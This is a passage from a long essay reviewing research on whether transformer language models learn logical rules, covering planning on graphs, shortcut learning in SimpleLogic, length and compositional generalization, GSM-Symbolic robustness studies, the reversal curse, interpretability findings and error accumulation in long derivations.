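In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left the correct nodes in view but trained the model to predict several tokens at once. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, although the model still wrote one token at a time at test time. They proved for a simplified two-layer model that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches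 it to attend to the goal. The second layer then finds the node that points to it. On 3-SAT, training the model to predict seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Larger graphs are harder. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), multi-token methods failed on some of the graph sizes tested, while a model that learned to predict its own next internal vector succeeded on all of them.

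Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the shortcut is not the whole explanation. The task becomes learnable with ordinary teacher forcing after small changes, such as training on paths of mixed lengths or sometimes naming a node in the middle of the correct path as the goal. Neither change removes the shortcut, but both give the model practice on shorter versions of the backward trace. In another test, the model first had to match the first node of every path with its last node, which requires no planning. It learned this and the main task in only 4 of 80 runs. The hard part therefore seems to be following a path through a shuffled list in one pass, not choosing between paths. None of Frydenlund's fixes worked on larger graphs.

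The difficulty also depends on where the graph is stored. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to memorise the arrows of one fixed graph, instead of giving it a new graph in each prompt. They also trained it to name the first node on the path to 75% of the goals. For the remaining goals, it named the first node with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The model had given nodes on the same path similar vectors, so it could pick whichever possible first node had the vector closest to the goal's, without tracing the path. Such vectors appeared even when the model was trained only on single arrows, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain.

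The path-star graph shows that training can miss a simple procedure that the architecture can express. It is much weaker evidence for Bachmann and Nagarajan's suspicion that next-token training cannot teach planning in general, because the failure disappears after minor changes.

### SimpleLogic

A model can also score almost perfectly on Horn rules without having learned forward chaining. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles like the one about the water tank. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 statements, such as "Alice is happy", and rules with one to three premises. The model has to decide whether a given statement follows, which takes at most six reasoning steps.

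"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" uses BERT, a transformer that reads the whole text in both directions and here outputs only true or false. The researchers first set its weights by hand so that one layer reads the logic puzzle and each later layer carries out a round of forward chaining. This model solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on two samples of 560,000 puzzles. In the "rules first" sample, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements follow. In the "answers first" sample, it decided at random which statements should be true, then picked facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every SimpleLogic puzzle, but with different frequencies. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of reasoning steps:

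| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both samples. Training on a mixture of the two did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% on a third sample that differed only slightly from the second.

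The models had learned statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. An extra rule can only add to the statements that follow, so a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the "rules first" sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the sample to remove this clue from most puzzles, accuracy on six-step puzzles from the other sample rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

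Removing all such clues by rebalancing is impractical. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing just one combination of three clues would require generating at least 55 times as many puzzles. The clues also follow from logic itself, so any natural collection of puzzles will contain some.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found an easier way to weaken the clues. They paired each puzzle with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, which lowered the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They trained a text generator both to answer immediately and to write out the derivation, and let each position in the puzzle attend to the positions before and after it.

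For 8-layer models that answered immediately, adding derivations to the training data raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on "answers first" puzzles of up to six steps. The paired puzzles added about 7 points, but only when the model also trained on derivations. Without derivations, removing the clues left the model little to learn from.

Adding layers, up to 128, made the model's immediate answers as accurate as its answers after a written derivation for puzzles of up to six steps. For puzzles of 7 to 12 steps, which were not in the training data, the model still did better when it wrote out its steps. Zhang and colleagues' handmade weights need only eight layers for six steps, so the trained model used its layers far less efficiently.

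### When small parts of the input give no clue

Gradient descent improves a model gradually, so it needs partial solutions that are better than guessing. Suppose 12 people stand in either one ring of 12 or two rings of six, and each names the person on their right. Any five of their answers are equally likely in both arrangements, so a model that has learned to combine only five answers can't tell the arrangements apart better than chance.

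Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of difficulty in 2024. It is the smallest number of tokens one has to look at, besides knowing how often each token occurs, to predict the answer better than guessing. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if this number stays fixed as inputs grow. For the two kinds of rings, it grows in proportion to the number of people. They called this obstacle the locality barrier and later renamed it the globality barrier. They proved that it keeps a noisy form of gradient descent from succeeding on a variant of the task with one ring or three. A model faces the same barrier on long chains of one-premise rules if it has to answer immediately.

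Extra tokens help only if training guides the model on what to write in them. A chain of thought helps if each step depends on only a few earlier tokens, as when the model goes round a ring one person at a time. Abbe and colleagues also trained models to compute each step from the question and the previous step alone. On some arithmetic tasks, these models could handle inputs almost twice as long as those they were trained on.

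### Functions that depend on every bit

By this measure parity should be easy, because the number of 1s settles whether it is odd. In practice, transformers struggle to learn parity, and Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered a different explanation in 2024. It uses average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of 101 bits:

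| Question | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 |
| Are most of the bits 1? | about 8 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 101 |

Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, small random changes to its weights ruin the result, and the longer the input, the smaller the change needed. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights or stay at them, so training favours less sensitive functions. Chiang and Cholak's handmade weights for parity fit this account, since they rely on layer normalisation to enlarge a tiny difference.

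In their experiments, the solutions that training found for parity became more fragile as inputs grew longer, but the solutions for majority did not. A chain of running parities avoids this problem because each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit.

Sensitivity may not explain why models struggle to learn the path-star task. Frydenlund notes that parity can be rewritten as a path-star task, which suggests a connection. But giving the model several nodes of the correct path, which should make the answer less sensitive to any one of them, worked worse than giving it one node chosen at random.

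### Inputs longer than those in training

Even a model that is right on every input of up to 50 tokens may be wrong at 51, because many settings of the weights give the same outputs on short inputs but different outputs on longer ones. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language that has only operations a transformer can easily carry out.

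Xinting Huang and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in 2024 with a related language, C-RASP. Its programs can count the positions up to the current one that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Majority takes three lines:

- ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1
- zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0
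- answer(i) = whether ones(i) is greater than zeros(i)

The language also has limited access to positions, so a program can look a fixed number of tokens back.

Their theorem concerns an idealised form of training. This training selects a transformer that minimises a penalty for large weights and complicated use of positions, among all transformers that are correct on inputs up to length n/2. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, the selected transformer is correct up to length n once n is large enough. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this transformer or specify how large n has to be.

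They tested the theory by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on up to 150:

| Task | Is there a C-RASP program? | Did it work on longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a text in which no token repeats | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a text with repeated tokens | No | No |
| Parity | No | No |
| Addition | No | No |

The two copying tasks show that a small detail, such as whether tokens repeat, can matter. If no token repeats, the model can find the current token in the original and write the one after it. This method fails on "abac" because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and "c" in another. There is also no C-RASP program that can determine from a log of openings, closings and waits whether a valve is open now, because counting events does not show whether an opening or a closing came last.

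### Proofs that training succeeds

For some tasks, researchers have proved that gradient descent finds a procedure that works on problems longer than those in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer without positional encodings. The model is given a starting state and a series of actions, and it writes the state after each action.

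How well training on short series of actions carries over to longer ones depends on the actions. If the states are the positions of a dial and the actions are turns, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and the model can handle series much longer than those in training. If the task is instead to follow a ball under one of five cups while someone rearranges them, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take the ball from the first place to the third. The model then handles series that are longer than those in training only by a constant factor.

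Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. With the dial, training concentrates attention on the one action that matters at each step. With the cups, attention stays more spread out across distracting actions in the text, which does more harm as the text gets longer.

The model can overcome this by training on its own output. Each round of training on its own chains doubles the length of problem it can solve, from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹, so ten rounds increase that length about a thousandfold, up to a maximum that the set-up fixes. Following the ball is a version of the cup problem, which one forward pass cannot solve at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1. This result was the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve a problem of this kind by writing out steps.

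Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can also learn depth-first search from written records of searches and then carry it out on graphs it has not seen. The proof assumes training data that treat all node names alike and an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Fine-tuning on more realistic puzzles has gone less well. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a search program solved 71% of one kind of cryptarithm, a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits, while a fine-tuned model solved 5%. When the training data spelled out the search, including backtracking, the model looped and ran out of space on 64% to 72% of puzzles because it did not keep track of what it had already tried. Such failures are not inevitable, since Brösamle and Eckstein's transformer did learn to backtrack on Sudoku.

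### Which combinations training has to cover

No training set can contain every combination of rules, so a model has to handle combinations it has never seen. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) examined when models succeed at this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They used six operations on strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. They trained each small transformer on some sequences of these operations and tested it on new ones. Some models learned to give only the final result, while others wrote out the result of every operation.

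The models that gave only the final result scored between 70% and 100% in some tests and zero in others. The difference came mostly from test sequences that give the same result as ones the model has practised. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting. A model that has practised the first sequence can answer the second without combining the two operations.

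To measure this effect, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence belonged to a group that also appeared in training, and 4% when none did. In a separate test, each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so no two sequences were equivalent. Accuracy on new sequences was then exactly zero, even for those with only two operations. The network that Willkomm and colleagues retested failed in a similar way, as it could do each step of a chain but not the whole chain.

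Models that wrote out every intermediate result did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same length as those in training. But they, too, needed the training data to cover each operation in each position. Their accuracy fell as the frequency of an operation in a given position differed more between training and test. They also did worse on sequences much shorter or longer than those in training, partly because a different length changes which operations appear where.

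Pruthi and colleagues found the first effect in a larger model as well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other programs that compute the same functions as the test programs, even after they replaced the function names with random strings. Fine-tuning helped only a little on functions that did not appear in training in any form.

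## How trained models fail when a familiar problem is changed

Pruthi and colleagues wrote their own training data, so they could check exactly which combinations their models had been trained on. Outsiders cannot check this for a commercial model, but they can change a familiar kind of problem in a way that doesn't affect the rule and see whether the answers stay correct. The best-known studies of this kind are from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but people still cite the results as evidence that language models cannot reason.

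### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that consist of many small steps. Two were multiplication and logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet. The third was to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible, without picking two that are next to each other in the list.

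They drew each solution as a computation graph. Every intermediate result is a node, and arrows lead to it from the results it depends on. School multiplication of 7 × 49 gives these nodes:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34.
3. Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

The graph's depth is the length of the longest path from the input to the answer. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

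GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three tasks that Dziri and colleagues tested, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of up to $50,000 per run, did not help.

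They concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces of computations from training. Their evidence was that:

- The models learned shortcuts for parts of the answer. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.
- When a model answered correctly, the computations it needed had appeared in the training data much more often than when it answered wrongly.
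- When the fine-tuned model got a four-digit by two-digit product right, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time.

This evidence is not conclusive. Computations that recur often in training may also be easier, which could explain why models get them right more often. When a model gives a correct answer after faulty steps, it may have remembered the product, or it may have computed it within its forward passes and ignored the steps. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not look inside the models. A model that has learned a real procedure could also fail on larger numbers if the procedure stops working beyond the trained lengths, as the work on C-RASP gives reason to expect. Multiplication is in TC0, so suitable weights exist, but training did not find them.

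*Faith and Fate* also made the broader claim that writing from left to right creates a fundamental problem that step-by-step solutions cannot fix. Results from later models are evidence against this claim. In early 2025 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, struggled to multiply two numbers only when both had more than about 13 digits. School multiplication of two 13-digit numbers takes 169 single-digit products, compared with nine for three-digit numbers. Bill Yuchen Lin, a co-author of *Faith and Fate*, and other colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 solved about 81% of a new set of a thousand logic grid puzzles, while GPT-4o solved about 32%, though accuracy still fell as the puzzles grew.

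### New names, new numbers and a useless clause

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that developers long used to compare models. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen the answers in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with extra steps, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem contains an additional clause that has no bearing on the answer. They tested 25 models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them:

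| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One clause that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by far the most. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and paper for $19, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, mostly did not help.

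Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and were instead imitating solutions from their training data.

### Whether the drops are real

The first objection to comparing scores on original and altered problems was statistical. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov point out that scores on 100 problems vary by chance. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each problem correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3 points, and its scores over 50 sets of problems should range from roughly 65% to 85%. One Llama model that originally scored 74% ranged only from about 69% to 81%.

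Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four differences may come from copying errors. They involve the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives each of these models the same scores on the altered problems as its chat version, although the two versions score very differently on the original problems.

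The altered problems also required harder arithmetic. In one template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's overall score fell by about as much.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, but in four of them the change was no longer significant after correcting for the size of the numbers. The remaining weaknesses differed from model to model. The decline in phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had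 trouble with arithmetic. The decline in gemma-2b disappeared when the worked examples first listed the given quantities, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Only two models seemed to rely simply on patterns from training. All of these models were small and are now old.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that average scores are the wrong measure. If only a name in a problem changes, from Sophie to Emma, someone should either solve both versions or fail both, depending on whether they understand the problem. They showed that Gemma 2 9B was not consistent in this way. The reply is a good one because a model can score 80% on two versions of the same problem set while failing different problems each time. Such a model lacks what Højer calls transformation invariance, even if its average stays the same. But this inconsistency shows only that the model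 applies its method unreliably, not that it has no method.

### Whether the useless clause is useless

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. But some of the clauses may be relevant. If a problem mentions that five of Oliver's kiwis were smaller than average, a reader might suspect that those five are not supposed to count.

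*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. With all of these clauses included, the drop in accuracy closely matched the original one. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

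GPT-4o was the same version that was current in 2024, so better models do not explain the difference. The filter might, because a language model chose which clauses to keep and may have removed exactly those that confuse language models. Claude, as a second judge, disagreed with GPT-5.5 on many clauses, but the drop was undetectable whichever judge did the filtering. With 117 problems, the test could also miss a drop of a few points. Ambiguity does not excuse the answer about Liam, because the question was what he should pay now.

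Most likely, much of the original drop came from models treating doubtful information as a hint, and some came from real mistakes. Leading models of early 2026 made few such mistakes on clearly irrelevant clauses.

### The reversal curse

If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models do not make this step with facts they learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 different wordings, and then asked about them in both orders:

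| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and additional facts stated in both orders made no difference.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested for the effect in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the child in only 33% of those pairs, even when one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what texts GPT-4 was trained on. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. That example no longer tests for the effect, because discussions of the paper have put the reversed fact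 on the web.

When the prompt contained "A is B", the same models, including GPT-4, could infer "B is A". So the reversal curse shows that training on a fact does not apply the rule "if A is B, then B is A" to it, but not that the model lacks the rule. Very small models can fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) studies such errors in models of about GPT-2's size, using sentences about fathers and sons.

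The training objective explains the asymmetry. "A is B" and "B is A" are different texts, and the chain rule does not link their probabilities. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that training on the first text directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. More text alone does not solve this. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that most facts are rare, so even the whole internet may state many of them in only one order. They trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. A different objective can also help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored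 zero.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models given ordinary next-token training still fail to reverse facts that appear in only one direction in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on 20,000 artificial facts, nearly all in both directions, but left out the reverse of 200. Despite thousands of examples of the reversal rule, the model scored close to 0% on the 200 missing reversals.

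Before each full fact, they then placed a copy with some words hidden, so the model had to predict the missing words from what came after them. Accuracy on the artificial facts rose to 99.5%, and on invented celebrities to 45.0%. If they never hid the first name, accuracy went back to zero. Inside the trained models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a classifier could not find a common operation that turned one into the other, though Coda-Forno and colleagues note that it could detect only simple, linear operations. The models with the better training seem to have stored each fact twice.

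Of the three failures, this is the most robust for the question of logical rules, because it follows from how the models learn. It is also narrow, and a developer can avoid it by putting the relevant facts in the prompt or training on them in both orders.

### Looking inside the model

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, so researchers have also studied the methods. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how Llama 3 and other models solve short arithmetic problems, such as 226 − 68, in a single forward pass. They found that the models relied on a small share of their neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. Switching off the neurons for one pattern mainly reduced accuracy on problems that fit it. The researchers found no general procedure for subtraction.

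Such a collection of heuristics can still give exact answers. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165, and a third favours results ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three. But unlike the procedure children learn at school, patterns tied to particular ranges don't help with numbers outside those ranges.

Other studies have found mechanisms that look much more like rules. Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights short sequences that follow a pattern, such as "fox cup fox, hat pen hat, ink dog". The next word should be "ink", whatever the words mean. They found attention heads that do this in three stages:

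1. Heads in early layers replace each word with a label for its role, such as "first item" or "second item".
2. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of labels, here "first, second, first".
3. Heads in later layers look up which word currently has the label "first", and produce "ink".

When the researchers copied the internal label from one prompt into another, the output changed as this account predicts. Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network would need an operation on labels that works for any words, although a model may use such an operation for this task and not for others.

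In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that when a prompt says where Alice and Bob live, the model adds matching markers to each person and their place. Swapping the markers makes the model answer that Alice lives where Bob does. In 2025 Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière watched such a mechanism form. They trained a transformer on short programs such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b", mixed in irrelevant lines, and asked for the value of c. The model first guessed among the numbers in the program, then learned to favour lines near the beginning, and finally learned to follow the chain of assignments. It kept the earlier shortcuts and built the general method on top of them.

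So the same kind of network can contain both heuristics and rules, and which it uses depends on the task and the stage of training. How much an experiment can say about this depends on its method:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the problem | Whether answers survive the change | Why they do or do not |
| Training a classifier on the model's vectors | That the vectors contain some information | Whether the model uses it |
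| Switching off neurons or heads | That the model needs them for the tested prompts | What they compute, and whether others could take over |
| Copying vectors from one prompt to another | That a vector carries a particular piece of information the model uses | Whether this holds for prompts nobody tested |

None of these methods can show that a model will follow a rule in every case. That would require an account of the mechanism complete enough to support a proof.

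### What a failure can establish

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a model always follows a rule, and the share of wrong answers in a fair sample measures how unreliable the model is. This is true whatever caused the errors, because a person who relies on a wrong answer is no better off if the model understood the problem but made an arithmetic mistake.

Failure on a changed problem is weak evidence that a model has no rule at all. In Kurtulush's comparison, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights solved 23.1% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 91.1% when it wrote out its steps. The weights were the same both times, so the low score could not have shown that the model lacked the method. In Długosz and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B left many answers empty when the examples used an unfamiliar layout, which reveals little about its mathematical ability.

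This defence could excuse any failure as a slip, so it should count only if someone identifies the obstacle, removes it, and the failure disappears. The filtered clauses and the written steps meet that test to varying degrees. The defence fails for the network that Willkomm and colleagues retested, because no such obstacle explains its errors on chains.

A more direct approach is to ask a model to state the rule. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, showed models 16 examples in which a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells of its own. The models had to write a program that produces the grids. A program that treats each letter separately needs a table with 40 entries, while one that simply lists all the examples needs 320. The first kind scores 100 and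 the second scores zero, and wrong grids lower the score:

| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule has the same structure in every column of the table, and only the position of the cells changes. The models did well mainly when the cells were next to each other in the text. When the cells were in random positions, o3-mini almost always produced the right grids, but it did so by listing the examples. GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every grid wrong. Since a list of examples is a correct program, o3-mini may have chosen it as a safe answer after failing to find a shorter one. These models date from early 2025 or before, and Xu and colleagues do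 not report results for later ones.

Failures of small or old models are a poor guide to how larger and newer ones perform. Qi and colleagues trained seven small transformers on grid puzzles. Even among these, increasing the size from 11 million to 88 million weights raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on ordinary puzzles and by 23 on the systematic set. The largest model still solved only 15.8% of the hardest puzzles.

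The mathematics that models produced in late 2026 is the strongest evidence against a general inability to reason logically. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof that VP ≠ VNP meet this definition. In both cases, most experts had expected the problem to stay open or, for the hypothesis, to have the opposite answer. Neither proof was in the training data, so a system that could only repeat solutions from that data could not have produced them.

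These proofs do not show that the same systems would solve every version of a school problem. A system can make many attempts at a proof and discard the ones that fail a check, so one correct proof in a thousand attempts can be enough to settle a famous conjecture. Following a rule reliably requires success in nearly every attempt, including routine ones. A model that misapplies modus ponens once in a thousand cases is still not guaranteed to apply it correctly.

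## Whether errors accumulate over long derivations

When a model writes a long derivation in one go, a single mistake can invalidate the lines that follow, because each line builds on the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that this problem makes autoregressive language models unfit for long answers of any kind.

### LeCun's calculation

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leading out of the smaller tree, a text of n tokens is correct with probability

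P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and according to PPC Land, a trade news site, he was still making the argument in September 2025. With e = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Tokens | Chance that the whole text is correct |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% |

Part of the argument doesn't assume that errors are independent. By the chain rule, the probability of staying inside the smaller tree for n tokens is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the probability that token i leads out, given that all earlier tokens stayed in. Under full sampling, the softmax keeps every token's probability above a fixed floor, so if at least one token leads out at every step, the product approaches zero as n grows. But if the floor is 4 × 10⁻²³, as in the earlier example, the probability of a correct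 text could stay above one half for about 10²² tokens.

So the conclusion depends on how large e is, which LeCun's slide does not estimate. Brösamle and Eckstein's results on the hardest Sudoku puzzles imply that e can be very small, with less than one fatal error per ten million tokens.

### Independent, constant and equally important errors

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing a list. They found that (1 − e)ⁿ fits the results of three reasoning models poorly. In their account, small errors in attention add up over the context and produce a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two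 adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 10, 63% at 100, 1% at 1,000 and 0.01% at 10,000. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 96% at length 10 and about one in 10²⁰ at length 10,000. The formula fitted most tasks well but failed completely on one. Even where it fits, accuracy still goes to zero, only more slowly.

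The error rate may also change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI agents have a constant error rate for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In 2026 Ord changed his mind because newer data suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on.

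*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why such data cannot settle the matter. Suppose half the tasks in a test have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 0.01%. After 100 steps, most of the runs still free of errors are on the easier tasks. The average error rate per step among the remaining error-free runs has therefore fallen from about 0.5% to 0.28%, although the rate is constant within every task.

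*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) drops the assumption that all tokens matter equally. If k of the n tokens are decisive and have error rate a, while the others have error rate b, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 50 decisive tokens out of 1,000, a = 0.001 and b = 0, the chance of a correct text is 95%. But having few decisive tokens helps only if most errors fall on the other tokens. If the model averages one error per 1,000 tokens and every error falls on the 50 decisive ones, a is 0.02 and the chance is 36%, about what LeCun's formula gives. In a derivation about the water tank, a model can vary the wording freely, but it has to get the names of the statements and every "not" right.

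### Adding repair and voting

A model that writes "the drain is open" may notice the mistake two lines later and correct it. Suppose a derivation that is on track goes wrong at each step with probability e, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. After n steps it is on track with probability

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this gives:

| Chance of repair per step (r) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
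|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 93.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

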